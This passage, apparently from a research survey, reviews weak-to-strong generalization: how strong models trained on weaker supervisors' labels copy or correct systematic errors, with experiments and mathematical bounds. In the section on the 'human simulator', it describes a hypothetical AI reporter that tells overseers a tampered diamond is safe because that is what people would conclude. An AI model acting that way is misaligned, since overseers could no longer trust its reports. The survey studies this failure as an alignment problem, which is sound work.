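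The gains in newer experiments are small. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues passed unselected chess labels up a chain of Qwen3 models, the largest student solved 39.1% of the puzzles, compared with 38.1% when the smallest model taught it directly. A smaller student in the same chain gained three points. On unfamiliar texts, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* reports almost the same PGRs for bootstrapping as for plain fine-tuning. EleutherAI tried a version without increasing model size. The trained student relabelled its training data, and a fresh copy of the same model learned from the new labels. Two rounds did not consistently improve results.

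### When students begin to copy

When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on new cases often rose at first and then fell, well before it had seen all the training data once. The student was learning to imitate the supervisor's answers, including its errors on certain kinds of case. This differs from memorising individual wrong labels, because the student had not yet seen any example twice.

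Burns and colleagues measured the damage by stopping each student's training at the point where it performed best, which they could identify only by using the correct answers. This raised the PGR by about 0.05 on reward modelling. On the language tasks, the PGR was about 0.15 higher than with training to the end, and about 0.10 higher than with stopping when the student agreed most with held-out weak labels.

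Choosing the best version of a model by testing it on faulty labels works when the errors are random, but that last comparison shows the method's limits. A weak supervisor makes the same kinds of mistake on the held-out cases as on the training cases, so a student that has begun to copy those mistakes agrees with more of the held-out labels and appears to improve when it is getting worse. The confidence loss reduced this problem. For the widest gaps between student and supervisor, using the correct answers instead of the weak labels to decide when to stop training improved results by about 0.15 with plain fine-tuning and only about 0.05 with the confidence loss.

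More data helps against random errors but does not solve this problem either. If the supervisor's errors are determined by the case, a flexible student with unlimited labels would learn to imitate the supervisor perfectly, and its PGR would be zero. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites large studies of language models trained on other models' outputs, in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage, even when the student was much larger than the teacher. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, found the same pattern in a mathematical simulation. Students with a good starting point quickly outperformed the supervisor, but with long enough training they slowly fell back towards its level.

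A more direct way to detect copying is to count how often the student and the supervisor give the same answer. Suppose the supervisor is right on 70% of questions with two possible answers, and the student agrees with it on 80%. Even if the student agrees on every question the supervisor gets right, they must share mistakes on the other 10% of questions, so the student has copied at least a third of the supervisor's errors. Burns and colleagues found agreement above the supervisor's accuracy in much of their data, on all three kinds of task. Students trained with the confidence loss agreed less with their supervisors, mainly because they repeated fewer of the supervisors' mistakes.

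The larger the student model, the less often it agreed with the supervisor on cases the supervisor got wrong. This was surprising because all the students were in effect trained to reproduce the supervisor's labels, and a larger network has more capacity to do so.

This trend may not continue with human supervisors. Pretraining gives a language model little practice at predicting a smaller model's mistakes, but much practice at predicting what people write, including their mistakes. A very capable model might therefore copy human errors easily. Burns and colleagues describe this as one of two main differences between their experiments and the real problem. When they varied the pattern of errors in the labels, students gained less from labels whose errors were easier to imitate.

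A student that copies its supervisor's errors may still represent the right answers more clearly inside. Burns and colleagues tested this with a *linear probe*, a weighted sum of a model's internal signals that researchers fit to labelled cases without changing the model. Averaged over some of the language tasks, a probe fitted to correct labels got 72% of answers right on the original pretrained models and 78% after the models were fine-tuned on weak labels. The second probe also clearly outscored the weakly trained students' own answers. Full fine-tuning on correct labels got 82%. Training on flawed labels had therefore made the right answers easier to read from the models' internal signals, although the students did not always give those answers. Fitting the probe still requires correct labels, though perhaps not many.

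### Whether the students already had the answers

The other main difference, which is harder to dismiss, is that the large models learned from an enormous amount of human writing and were tested on tasks that people can do. Simple science questions like those in the tests very probably appeared in the training text in some form, along with discussions of their answers. A student that beats its supervisor on such questions may only be reproducing what competent people wrote. A superhuman model would have had to work out for itself anything it knew beyond human knowledge, and that knowledge may be harder to elicit. Burns and colleagues call this problem *pretraining leakage* and accept that it could make their results too optimistic.

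Some of the paper's own results strengthen the objection. On seven language tasks, the models received no fine-tuning and instead saw five correctly answered examples before each question. On many of these tasks, the largest models did about as well as they did after fine-tuning on correct labels. If five examples are enough to bring out what a model already knows, it is less impressive that thousands of flawed labels can do the same.

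Uzunoğlu and colleagues' experiments allow a rough estimate of how much of the student's lead comes from the labels at all, because they also scored each student before fine-tuning. These are average accuracies on five sets of multiple-choice questions about general knowledge. The last two columns follow from the others. One is the PGR, and the other is the same calculation starting from the untrained student instead of the supervisor:

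| Supervisor and student | Supervisor | Student before fine-tuning | Student after weak labels | Student after correct labels | PGR | Share of possible training gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo2, 1B and 7B | 43.1% | 65.1% | 69.3% | 73.8% | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| OLMo2, 1B and 13B | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 81.2% | 0.83 | 0.12 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B and 8B | 52.6% | 77.3% | 83.8% | 85.2% | 0.96 | 0.82 |
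| Qwen3, 0.6B and 14B | 52.6% | 79.4% | 86.0% | 87.0% | 0.97 | 0.87 |

The larger OLMo2 student finished 31.6 points ahead of its supervisor, but it had been 30.7 points ahead before it saw a single label. Its PGR of 0.83 looks like a triumph of weak supervision, and the supervision added less than one point. The Qwen3 students are a different case. Their supervisor was right only about half the time, yet its labels brought them most of the improvement that correct labels would have brought. The supervisor can hardly have taught them many facts, so the labels must mainly have helped them to use what they already knew, perhaps by showing them what kind of answer to give. (The supervisors here had no fine-tuning of their own, unlike those of Burns and colleagues, so these PGRs are not comparable with the earlier ones.)

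Pretraining does seem to be what allows a language model to outperform a weaker supervisor. Yao and colleagues took hundreds of versions of two large models, saved at successive points during pretraining, and trained each version on preference labels from a smaller model. The earliest versions, roughly the first 15 of 154 for one of the models, Pythia-6.9B, did not outperform the supervisor. Later versions did, and their advantage grew before levelling off. The best-performing versions were those in which a linear probe could most easily identify the preferred reply before any weak supervision. This confirms that the student draws on something it already learned, but it doesn't show whether that is a general understanding of the task or a memory of human answers, since pretraining supplies both.

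That requires a student whose pretraining contained no answers, and Burns and colleagues found one in image recognition. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and the students were DINO models, which are pretrained on images without labels. AlexNet labelled 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection with 1,000 categories of object. Burns and colleagues used these labels to train a linear probe on top of each student's network, which they left unchanged. On 10,000 other photographs, AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time and the larger student 64.2%. With correct labels, the larger student reached 74.9%, so its PGR was 0.42. The smaller student scored 60.7%, or 63.7% with correct labels, for a PGR of 0.58.

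These students can't have been recalling anyone's answers. They had learned which photographs resemble one another, and that was enough to improve on the labels. Some of the improvement may come from the same voting among similar cases that corrects random errors, since AlexNet's wrong answers can scatter across 1,000 categories. But voting works only if the student groups the right photographs together, and it learned to do that without labels. The experiment therefore answers the narrow objection that students beat weak supervisors only by repeating human answers from their training data. The broader objection remains, because people easily recognise objects in photographs, and nobody yet knows whether weak labels would work as well for drawing out knowledge that no person has.

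## When the supervisors' errors follow a pattern

Two supervisors who make the same number of mistakes can train models of very different quality, depending on which cases they get wrong.

Suppose two moderators label comments on a website as abusive or harmless. Seven comments in ten are plainly worded, and the other three are sarcastic insults, all of them abusive. Each moderator is right about 80% of the comments. The first makes random slips at the same rate on both kinds. The second is right about 95% of the plain comments, but he often takes sarcasm literally and is right about only 45% of the sarcastic insults. If we train one model on each moderator's labels, and each model learns the moderator's most common answer for every kind of comment, these are the results:

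| | Plain comments (70%) | Sarcastic insults (30%) | All comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| First moderator | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Model of the first moderator | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Second moderator | 95% | 45% | 80% |
| Model of the second moderator | 100% | 0% | 70% |

The second model ends up ten points worse than the moderator. It gains 3.5 points by correcting slips on the plain comments but loses 13.5 points on the sarcastic insults, because it mislabels even the ones the moderator got right.

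More labels make this worse. If the model gets 21 of the second moderator's labels on sarcastic insults, the right answer will be in the majority by luck about 32% of the time. With 101 labels the chance falls to 16%, and with 1,001 it is below 0.1%.

### How human errors depend on the case

Most experiments on faulty labels create the errors artificially, either completely at random or with some mix-ups more common than others, such as "car" for "truck". But with either method, a blurred picture of a truck is no more likely to get a wrong label than a sharp one. Noise is *case-dependent* (researchers usually say "instance-dependent") when the case itself also makes a difference:

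P(label | case, truth) ≠ P(label | truth)

*An Instance-Dependent Simulation Framework for Learning with Label Noise* (Gu, Masotto and colleagues, 2021) says the chance of a labelling error should also depend on the labeller, since experts make fewer mistakes than novices.

Human errors do seem to follow a pattern. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* collected three labels from online workers for each of 50,000 small photographs in ten categories, then divided each category into five clusters of pictures that looked alike to a neural network. Within a category, the workers' mistakes differed between clusters far more than chance would explain, so the mistakes did not depend only on the true category. In a second collection, with 100 categories, the most common human label for pictures of pine trees, shrews and streetcars was wrong. Some of these "errors" are not real, because some pictures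 contain two things. For example, workers tended to label a man holding a flatfish "man" when the official answer was "flatfish".

*Human-annotated label noise and their impact on ConvNets* (2023) found the same with remote-sensing images, which show the ground from above. People mislabelled some categories more often than others and, within a category, some images more often than others.

The pattern of the errors affected what networks learned from the ten-category photographs. About 82% of the individual workers' labels were right, and networks trained on them in the standard way scored 85% to 86% on new pictures. *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* also trained networks on artificial errors that confused the same categories at the same rates as the workers did but did not depend on the individual picture. Those networks scored about 91%. So the networks beat their labels by about nine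 points when the errors were artificial, but only about three when they were human.

Some training methods designed for noisy labels closed that gap almost completely, though. With 100 categories, it was only about one point even under standard training.

Gu and colleagues got a more mixed result with simulated labellers. They trained a varied set of models on correct labels and then had those models label new pictures. The models' errors resembled human errors somewhat more than random errors do. They tended to do more harm than the same number of random errors on tasks with two possible answers, as expected, but less harm on tasks with more answers. The second result is hard to explain with the simple account, because random errors spread over many wrong answers should be the easiest to outvote. One possible reason is that case-dependent errors fall mostly on the hard cases and leave the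 labels on easy cases almost free of errors.

The share of wrong labels is weak evidence of how they are distributed. *Benchmarking Instance-Dependent Label Noise with Controlled Corruptions* (2026) found that a higher error rate did not necessarily mean that the errors depended more strongly on the case.

### Tests that change only the pattern

Burns and colleagues ran several experiments that kept the accuracy of the weak labels fixed and changed only which labels were wrong. In the first, each supervisor and student was a linear probe that answered science questions using the internal signals of one mid-sized language model. The supervisor could use only some of the signals, while the student could use those and more. The student could therefore reproduce every answer its supervisor gave, including the mistakes, by ignoring the extra signals.

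Students trained on these supervisors' labels were hardly more accurate than the supervisors. They also agreed with their supervisors much more often than the supervisors were right, so they had copied many of the mistakes. Burns and colleagues then flipped some of the correct labels at random until the set was exactly as inaccurate as the supervisors' labels. Students trained on this set were far more accurate than the labels they learned from.

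In a third version, Burns and colleagues combined the two kinds of error by adding random mistakes to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 signals. The student recovered roughly the supervisor's original accuracy. Training had removed the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as it did when Goldberg fitted equations to his psychologists' judgments.

*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) explains this mathematically for students that learn by fitting weights to fixed signals. Such a student inherits the part of the supervisors' error that its signals can express and filters out the rest. In one of the paper's examples, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in each of two cases. The student's error is 3 when its signals cannot express the largest part of the supervisors' error, and 6 when they can.

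People can't always tell from the labels which of these situations they are in. Li and Cai construct two possible truths that fit exactly the same supervisor's labels and student's answers. The student's squared error is 3 lower than the supervisor's under one truth and 1 higher under the other. Even unlimited unlabelled data would not help distinguish them, but some correct labels would. All their experiments use artificial data, and their theory doesn't cover a large network whose signals change during fine-tuning.

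Burns and colleagues did test full fine-tuning on their language tasks. They started from correct labels and flipped as many as a weak model would have got wrong, choosing them in different ways:

- at random
- on the longest texts
- on the shortest texts
- where a strong model trained on correct labels was least confident
- where that model was most confidently correct

The students' results varied widely, although every set of labels was equally accurate. With random errors, students often kept improving throughout training. With a real weak model's errors, they often improved at first and then began to copy the errors. With errors on the longest texts, the copying started much sooner, presumably because "give the opposite answer if the text is long" is an easy rule to learn. A labeller who skims would make a milder version of this mistake, though no real labeller gets every long text wrong.

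In the most extreme test, Burns and colleagues made the weak supervisor's answers trivial to copy by adding a sentence to every question that stated the supervisor's answer and asked what the student thought. The average performance gap recovered fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With the confidence loss, which rewards the student for its own answers, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046.

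The students had the same pretraining and labels as before. The only difference was that they could read the supervisor's answer instead of having to predict it. The confidence loss still helped on several tasks, but it reinforces whatever the student already tends to answer, and here the student had probably learned to repeat the supervisor's answer before the loss took full effect. Real supervisors don't write their answers into the question, so these results are a worst case. But they show that a strong model won't always use its better knowledge when its labels are wrong.

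### The human simulator

A very capable model might not need to read the supervisor's answer, because it could work out what a person would say. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes this danger with a thought experiment about an AI that guards a diamond in a vault.

The system considers many possible plans and predicts what the vault's camera will show after each. People watch the predicted video and judge whether the diamond is safe. But a complicated plan might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera, so that the video looks fine even though the diamond is gone. To predict the video accurately, the system must somehow represent the tampering. So its developers train an extra component, the *reporter*, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there, using people's answers in simple cases as labels.

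Christiano and colleagues point out that two different reporters would fit those labels. The *direct translator* translates what the system represents about the vault into human terms. The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video. They give the same answers whenever people are right. When the tampering is too clever for people to notice, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe.

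If people made predictable mistakes in the training labels, training would favour the human simulator over the direct translator. Suppose they label 10,000 videos and get 20 wrong because something in those videos misleads them. A perfect direct translator's answers would differ from those 20 labels, while a perfect human simulator's would match all 10,000, so the simulator would fit the labels better. Random slips don't create this preference, since the simulator can't predict them either.

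This problem could get worse with more capable models. The model trained on the second moderator's labels failed on sarcastic insults because it treated them all alike and most of their labels were wrong. A model that understood in detail how people judge could divide cases much more finely, until nearly every predictable human mistake belonged to a kind of case that people usually get wrong. It would then gain almost nothing from correct labels outvoting wrong ones. At best, it would be as accurate as a person who made these predictable mistakes but no random ones.

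Christiano and colleagues don't think mistakes in the labels are the hardest part of the problem. If something else in the training favoured the direct translator, a few mistakes might not stop the model from learning it. They estimate that if 10,000 examples were enough to teach the direct translator, developers would have to keep the error rate well below one in 10,000. That is very strict for ordinary labelling, but developers could choose cases that people find easy.

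They also suggest ways to make mistakes less harmful. Developers could penalise an answer only when a person is confident that another is better, train an AI critic to point out how the person might be wrong, or recheck the few labels that most influence the reporter's answers on confusing cases. They worry more that both reporters fit perfect labels equally well, so even removing every mistake would not guarantee that training produces the direct translator.

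The argument shows that a human simulator is possible, but not how likely it is. Christiano and colleagues look for any plausible case in which a training method would fail. In practice, it might be easier for a network to report what it represents about the vault than to simulate a person watching a video.

### Whether larger models will copy more

The human simulator may be a reason to doubt that the encouraging results with weak model supervisors would hold for human ones. Perhaps strong students beat weak models partly because they are bad at imitating those models, and would imitate people much better.

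Larger students repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, which optimists can take as a sign that more capable models rely more on what they know. But Burns and colleagues also cite earlier work in which networks had surprising difficulty matching another network's outputs, even when they were large enough to do so. If that difficulty explains the trend, then the trend depends on the peculiar mistakes of small models and might not hold for human mistakes.

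Pretraining on human writing is one reason to expect human mistakes to be easier to copy. Similarly, Christiano and colleagues argue that any system that predicts a world with people in it already needs a good model of human behaviour, which a reporter could reuse. Their main argument doesn't depend on this, since a reporter could also learn to simulate people from scratch. In the photograph experiments, networks trained only on images gained much less from human labels than from labels with artificial errors, so human mistakes can be learnable even without any text.

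How much this matters probably depends on the mistake. Common misconceptions appear often in print, so a language model should be able to predict them easily. It may have much less evidence for predicting when a tired reviewer will miss a flaw in a million lines of unfamiliar code. Such an oversight may also depend on chance, in which case training on many labels could correct it. But if reviewers reliably miss a certain kind of flaw, the model could learn to miss it too, even if no text in its pretraining described the habit.

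Counting shared mistakes can't fully settle the question, because two models may make the same mistake without either copying the other. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) reports that models' mistakes are becoming more similar as models become more capable. A better check would use human supervisors on tasks with known answers. Burns and colleagues suggest having third graders supervise the strongest models, which would combine a large gap in ability with real human mistakes.

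### When the supervisor relies on the background

A supervisor can also pick up systematic errors from the examples it learned from. Photographs usually show cows in pastures and camels in deserts, so a model can learn to recognise a cow partly by the grass. The link between cows and grass is a *spurious correlation*, one that holds in the training data but isn't part of the task. A supervisor that relies on it tends to mislabel exceptions, such as a cow in a desert.

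Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, studied whether a strong student can still beat such a supervisor. They found that it depends on the share of exceptions both among the pictures the supervisor learned from and among the pictures it then labels for the student.

Their theory is about models that predict numbers. In its simplest case, the student has plenty of labels, and the two models represent backgrounds in unrelated ways. Call the share of exceptions *a* in the supervisor's training data, *b* in the student's and *t* in the test. Up to a common factor, the expected errors are then

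supervisor: k + m(t − a)²

student: 1 + m(b − a)²

*m* measures how sharply the exceptions differ from the other cases, and *k*, which is at least 2, grows with the complexity of the supervisor's representation of backgrounds. If *b* equals *a*, the student's second term disappears and the student always has the lower error. But suppose that *k* is 2, *m* is 20, and the exceptions make up 40% of the supervisor's data, 10% of the student's and 50% of the test. The supervisor's error is then 2 + 20 × 0.01 = 2.2, and the student's is 1 + 20 × 0.09 = 2.8, which more labels would not reduce.

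This happens because a student that ignores the background learns the supervisor's average error over the pictures it gets. That average is smallest when those pictures contain the same mix as the supervisor's own training data, because the errors then largely cancel out.

Liu and colleagues tested this with five pretrained image models on four sets of photographs. In one set, the background was a misleading clue to the type of bird, and in another, a person's age was linked to gender. When the supervisor was trained on balanced data, students gained more as their own data became more balanced. When the supervisor was trained on the original, skewed data, students beat it on all four sets if their own data were equally skewed, but their advantage shrank as their data became more balanced. Balancing only the student's data could therefore make the student worse.

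To improve results when the two mixes differ, Liu and colleagues trained the student a second time, using only the pictures on which it was most confident after the first round. They also replaced the usual penalty, −log p, with (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability the student gives the supervisor's label and q is a setting between 0 and 1. At p = 0.01, the usual penalty is 4.6, while the new one is 1.8 if q is 0.5. A wrong label to which the student gives a low probability therefore has less influence on its training.

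This second round raised average accuracy in 67 of 70 combinations of models, photographs and mixes. The mean relative improvement over ordinary weak-to-strong training ranged from 4.3% to 11.7% across the four sets. Using all the pictures instead of only the confident ones would have lowered accuracy by about 3 to 5 percentage points, and keeping the usual penalty would have lowered it by 0.5 to 3.5 points.

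When the supervisor's data were skewed and the student's were balanced, selecting confident cases worked partly by removing exceptions, which brought the student's mix closer to the supervisor's. Although the student then trained on fewer exceptions, its mean accuracy on the worst group also rose, by a relative 21%, 4% and 8% on the three datasets where that group was clearly defined.

A strong student may not correct every bias it meets. In Liu and colleagues' theory, the student's advantage shrinks as its representation of backgrounds becomes more like the supervisor's. If both models rely on grass in the same way to recognize cows, both will be wrong about the cow in the desert.

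## Why a stronger student does not copy every error

A strong student usually copies some of its supervisor's systematic errors and not others. Since 2024 several groups have tried to work out mathematically when this happens, using models far simpler than a language model. They have found more than one reason, and one group proved that a student trained on weak labels can still make errors no matter how many labels it gets.

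### The misfit bound

The simplest result concerns models that predict numbers, where a model's error is the average squared difference between its answers and the truth. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove that, under certain conditions,

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

The *misfit* is the average squared difference between the trained student's answers and the supervisor's. The student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least this amount.

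Suppose a schoolteacher marks essays. Let *a* be the quality of an essay's argument and *h* the neatness of its handwriting. Both are measured from the average essay, are uncorrelated, and have a mean square of 1. The correct mark is 3*a*, but she gives 4*a* + 2*h* because she puts too much weight on the argument and is swayed by neat handwriting. Her mark is therefore off by *a* + 2*h*, and her mean squared error is 1² + 2² = 5.

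Now suppose we train a model on her marks but give it typed copies of the essays. It can use *a* but not *h*, so the closest it can get to her marks is 4a. It misses them by 2h, so the misfit is 4. Its own marks are wrong by *a*, so its error is 5 − 4 = 1. The model can't reproduce her bias towards neat handwriting, but it can and does reproduce her overrating of arguments.

The proof is geometric. Each complete set of answers is a point, and the squared distance between two points is the average squared difference between their answers. The supervisor is at w and the truth is at t. The answers the student can give form a region, and training picks the point s in that region nearest to w. If the region is a flat plane, the line from w to s meets it at a right angle. The truth also lies in the plane, so w, s and t form a right-angled triangle. By Pythagoras' theorem, the supervisor's error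 equals the misfit (the squared distance from w to s) plus the student's error. If the region has edges, the angle at s can be wider than a right angle, and the student's error is then less than the supervisor's error minus the misfit.

In algebra, with E for the average over all cases,

E(w−t)² = E(w−s)² + E(s−t)² + 2E(w−s)(s−t)

and the bound holds as long as the last term isn't negative. To show that, move the student's answers a small fraction λ of the way towards the truth, to s + λ(t−s). The student could have given these answers too, and they can't fit the supervisor's labels better than s does, because s is the best fit. So

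E(s + λ(t−s) − w)² ≥ E(s−w)²

Multiplying out and dividing by λ leaves

λE(t−s)² + 2E(t−s)(s−w) ≥ 0

As λ shrinks to zero, the first term vanishes. What remains is E(t−s)(s−w) ≥ 0, which is the same as E(w−s)(s−t) ≥ 0.

### What the bound needs

The correct answer has to be one the student can give. Suppose handwriting did matter and the correct mark were 3a + 2h. The teacher's error would then be only 1. The model would still learn 4a from the typed copies, and the misfit would still be 4, but the model's error would be 5. The misfit would now measure the effect of handwriting, which the teacher marked correctly and the model left out.

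The bound guarantees a gain only if there is also some part of the supervisor's error that the student cannot express. A model given the handwritten pages would learn 4a + 2h exactly, with a misfit of 0 and an error of 5. "Stronger" is a slightly odd word for the student in this theory, because the student has to be better than the supervisor at expressing the truth and worse at expressing the supervisor's mistakes.

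The student's possible answers must also form a *convex* set, which means that if it can give two sets of answers, it can give any blend of them. The proof relies on this property to move the answers towards the truth. Suppose a student can answer only 0 or 5, the truth is 0 and the supervisor says 3. The student picks 5, which is nearer to 3, so its squared error is 25, worse than the supervisor's 9. A weighted sum of fixed signals meets the condition, and so does a network in which developers retrain only the last layer. The condition may be stricter than necessary. When Charikar and colleagues put a curved function after the weighted sum, which breaks convexity, the gain still closely matched the misfit for all three functions they tried.

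Finally, the student must find the best possible fit, which would take unlimited labels. Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for limited labels and for a truth the student can only approximate closely, but it adds error terms that shrink slowly. Halving the terms that depend on the number of labels takes 16 times as many labels. The added terms were substantial when the team predicted properties of molecules. On one dataset, the supervisor's error minus the misfit was −0.89, though a squared error cannot be negative, and the student's actual error was 1.39.

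Language models that choose between answers usually fail the convexity condition, because they convert their scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, do without convexity and without assuming that the student can express the truth. They average over many possible supervisors and students instead of studying one pair, and they pay for this with a remainder:

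student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit + remainder

For squared error, the remainder comes from the same last term as before. It is twice the square root of the student's error times the square root of the average squared difference between the student's answers and the average answers of all the supervisors who could have produced that student. If the student's answers match those averages, the remainder is zero and all of the misfit counts as gain. This is close to the old advantage of averaging many judges, except that the student is trained by only one of them.

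Xu and colleagues give an example in which the remainder vanishes as the student grows. With a quarter as many labels as the supervisor has weights, the student's error is below the supervisor's by three quarters of the variance of the supervisor's noise. But the supervisors' answers here are almost entirely noise, so the student gains mainly by reproducing less of it. The bound also becomes more favourable when the student is confident, if the penalty is the one developers normally use with probabilities. This may partly explain why Burns and colleagues' confidence loss helped.

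### Neighbours that disagree with the supervisor

In *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) begin with classification and how a student groups cases. Suppose a simple program labels film reviews by looking for certain words, and it treats "terribly" as a sign of a bad review. It mislabels "terribly moving" every time. A student that has read a great deal of text treats "terribly moving", "deeply moving" and "very moving" as nearly the same phrase. If it has to give all of them the same label, it fits the program's labels best by calling them all positive. The student therefore avoids the program's systematic mistake, because most of the cases it groups with "terribly moving" are labelled correctly.

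This works provided that the student answers neighbouring cases alike and that any sizeable group of mislabelled cases has enough correctly labelled neighbours, a property called *expansion*. The same reasoning covers cases that the supervisor leaves unlabelled, if they have labelled neighbours. The argument fails for the moderator who took sarcasm literally, because a sarcastic insult's closest neighbours are other sarcastic insults, and he mislabelled most of those too.

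### A supervisor barely better than chance

A student can learn to answer accurately even from a supervisor that is hardly better than guessing. Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Provable Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Benign Overfitting*, construct questions with two possible answers on which the supervisor's accuracy approaches 50% and the student's approaches 100% as the numbers of examples and signals grow.

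The correct answer depends only on whether one hidden signal is positive or negative. The supervisor learns from a small number of correct labels and has far more signals than labels, so it gives the hidden signal a little weight and spreads the rest over a huge number of irrelevant signals. The student could copy the supervisor perfectly, because it can use all the same signals. But the hidden signal stands out more in the student's representation, and its training method favours signals that stand out because it finds the smallest weights that fit the supervisor's labels. Each irrelevant weight barely affects those labels, and the student has too few of them to reconstruct all the irrelevant weights.

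Let λ be the strength of the hidden signal in the student's output compared with everything else in it. The student's accuracy is then

½ + (1/π)·arctan(λ)

which is 53% when λ is 0.1, 75% when it is 1, and 97% when it is 10. With too few weak labels, λ stays near zero and the student guesses as badly as its supervisor. There can also be too many, since Wu and Sahai expect the student to imitate the supervisor once the labels greatly outnumber the signals.

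The jump from chance to perfection depends on the convenient assumptions that the signals follow bell curves and that the correct answer lines up exactly with one of the signals that stand out. Wu and Sahai say such a jump is rare in practice, and they expect a student to move from one middling accuracy to a higher one. In their simulations, which gave the supervisor 50 correct labels, the student's accuracy rose gradually.

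### Learning the hard cases from the easy ones

*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) follows a student step by step through training. The images are artificial and contain easy clues, hard clues or both, along with random noise. Each hard clue comes in two opposite forms that mean the same thing. The supervisor only computes a weighted sum, in which the two forms cancel out, so it guesses on images that have only hard clues. The student has an extra layer and can learn both forms.

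In their simulation, 40% of images had only easy clues, 30% had only hard clues, and 30% had both. A supervisor that is right whenever there is an easy clue and guesses otherwise should score 70% + 15% = 85%, and the simulated supervisor scored 85.1%. It labelled images with both kinds of clue correctly because of the easy clues, and the student learns the hard clues from these images. About three quarters of all images with a hard clue had the right label.

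The outcome depended on how many weakly labelled images the student had:

- With 75, it fitted every label but was about as accurate as its supervisor on new images.
- With 2,000, it fitted the labels and clearly beat its supervisor.
- With 20,000, it was nearly perfect early in training and got worse as training went on.

Oh and colleagues prove that, when data is plentiful, the student reaches a point early in training where it gives the true answer for every training image, including the mislabelled ones. They observed the later decline but did not prove it. They attribute it to the student unlearning the hard clues, which can happen because of the same imbalance between correct and wrong labels that leads networks to memorise mistakes late in training. In the experiments with real language models, students often improved and then declined in the same way.

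The group also ran a test on real handwritten digits, some darkened to make them hard. The student scored 1.4 points below its supervisor with 500 weak labels, 2.4 points above with 1,000 and 0.7 points above with 2,500. This fits the theory, but scores varied by several points between runs at some sizes, so only the gain at 1,000 can be distinguished from noise.

### A student no more capable than its supervisor

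*An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, from September 2026, shows that a student can outperform its supervisor without the kinds of advantage it has in the accounts so far, such as better signals or an extra layer. Here the supervisor and student are both weighted sums of the same signals, and both train in the same way until they fit their labels exactly. The supervisor learns from noisy labels, and the student learns from the supervisor's answers on new cases.

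If the models have 1,000 weights and the student gets at least 1,000 labels, it copies the supervisor exactly and is no more accurate. With 600 labels, it can recover only part of the supervisor's solution. It keeps an average of 60% across all possible directions, and more in directions where cases vary a lot. If the supervisor's useful knowledge lies mostly in those directions and its noise mostly in the others, the student becomes more accurate than the supervisor. If cases vary equally in every direction, knowledge and noise shrink by the same share and the student does not improve on the supervisor.

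The paper works out the details for signals whose variance falls off as 1/i^α, where i is a signal's rank. When α is between 1 and 2, a large student gains if the number of labels is any fixed share of the number of weights below 100%. When α is between 2 and about 2.4, the upper limit of the proof, the student gains only if that share is above a critical value, because with fewer labels it loses too much useful knowledge. If the student does have more features than the supervisor, whichever is scarcer, the labels or the features, limits what it copies.

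### What pretraining adds

The account so far leaves open where a student's better signals come from. Two papers from May 2026 address this by including pretraining in their mathematical models. Yao and colleagues, who also tested students at successive stages of pretraining, study a task in which the answer depends on one hidden direction among many. They prove that if the number of labels grows only in proportion to the number of directions, a student starting from random weights fails to find the hidden one, even when all its labels are correct. Pretraining on unlabelled data can start the student close enough to the hidden direction that training on weak labels moves it closer.

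The guarantee has a floor. Besides a term for the size of the training steps, the student's squared distance from the truth includes

2φ²/μ²

where φ is how hard the supervisor's systematic errors push the student off course, and μ is how firmly the task itself pulls it back. Doubling the supervisor's bias quadruples this term, and more labels don't remove it. The proof also assumes that the most prominent pattern in the pretraining data points roughly towards the truth for the later task. The guaranteed starting zone is narrow, between 0.6 and 6.1 degrees from the truth in the examples Yao and colleagues worked out, but in simulations students succeeded from as far as about 50 degrees away.

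Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, assume that pretraining has taught the student which small group of directions matters for each task, but not which direction in the group is right. Weak labels then only have to pick out the right one. Ignoring constant and logarithmic factors, this takes s^1.5 examples for a group of s dimensions, or about 1,000 for a group of 100, regardless of the model's total number of dimensions. This is a precise version of the idea that weak labels elicit knowledge rather than teach it. But the proof guarantees only that the student finds the direction about as accurately as the supervisor did. It shows that weak labels can select the right feature while leaving the student's other skills intact, but not that the student becomes more accurate than its supervisor. Awano and Suzuki's experiments used only synthetic data.

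### How differently the two models err

Most of these accounts apply only if the supervisor makes mistakes that the student would not naturally make. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) examined this in real language models by measuring how far two models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Students gained more from weak labels when their mistakes overlapped less with the supervisor's. The paper attributes this to complementary knowledge, meaning that each model knows things the other doesn't. If so, weak labels do more than elicit what the student already knows. However, the finding is a correlation, and the tasks where a student differs most from its supervisor may also be those where it has most to gain for other reasons.

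It is also a reason for concern, because the same paper found that more capable models are making increasingly similar mistakes. As supervisors improve, their students may therefore have less to disagree with them about.

### When training does not reach the truth

Somerstep, Ritov and colleagues (2025) reach a less encouraging conclusion in *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization*. In their theory, a pretrained model mixes several styles of answering, such as a careful expert's and a careless amateur's, in certain proportions. Developers want different proportions, such as only the expert's. The weak supervisor shows the right proportions but answers badly within each style.

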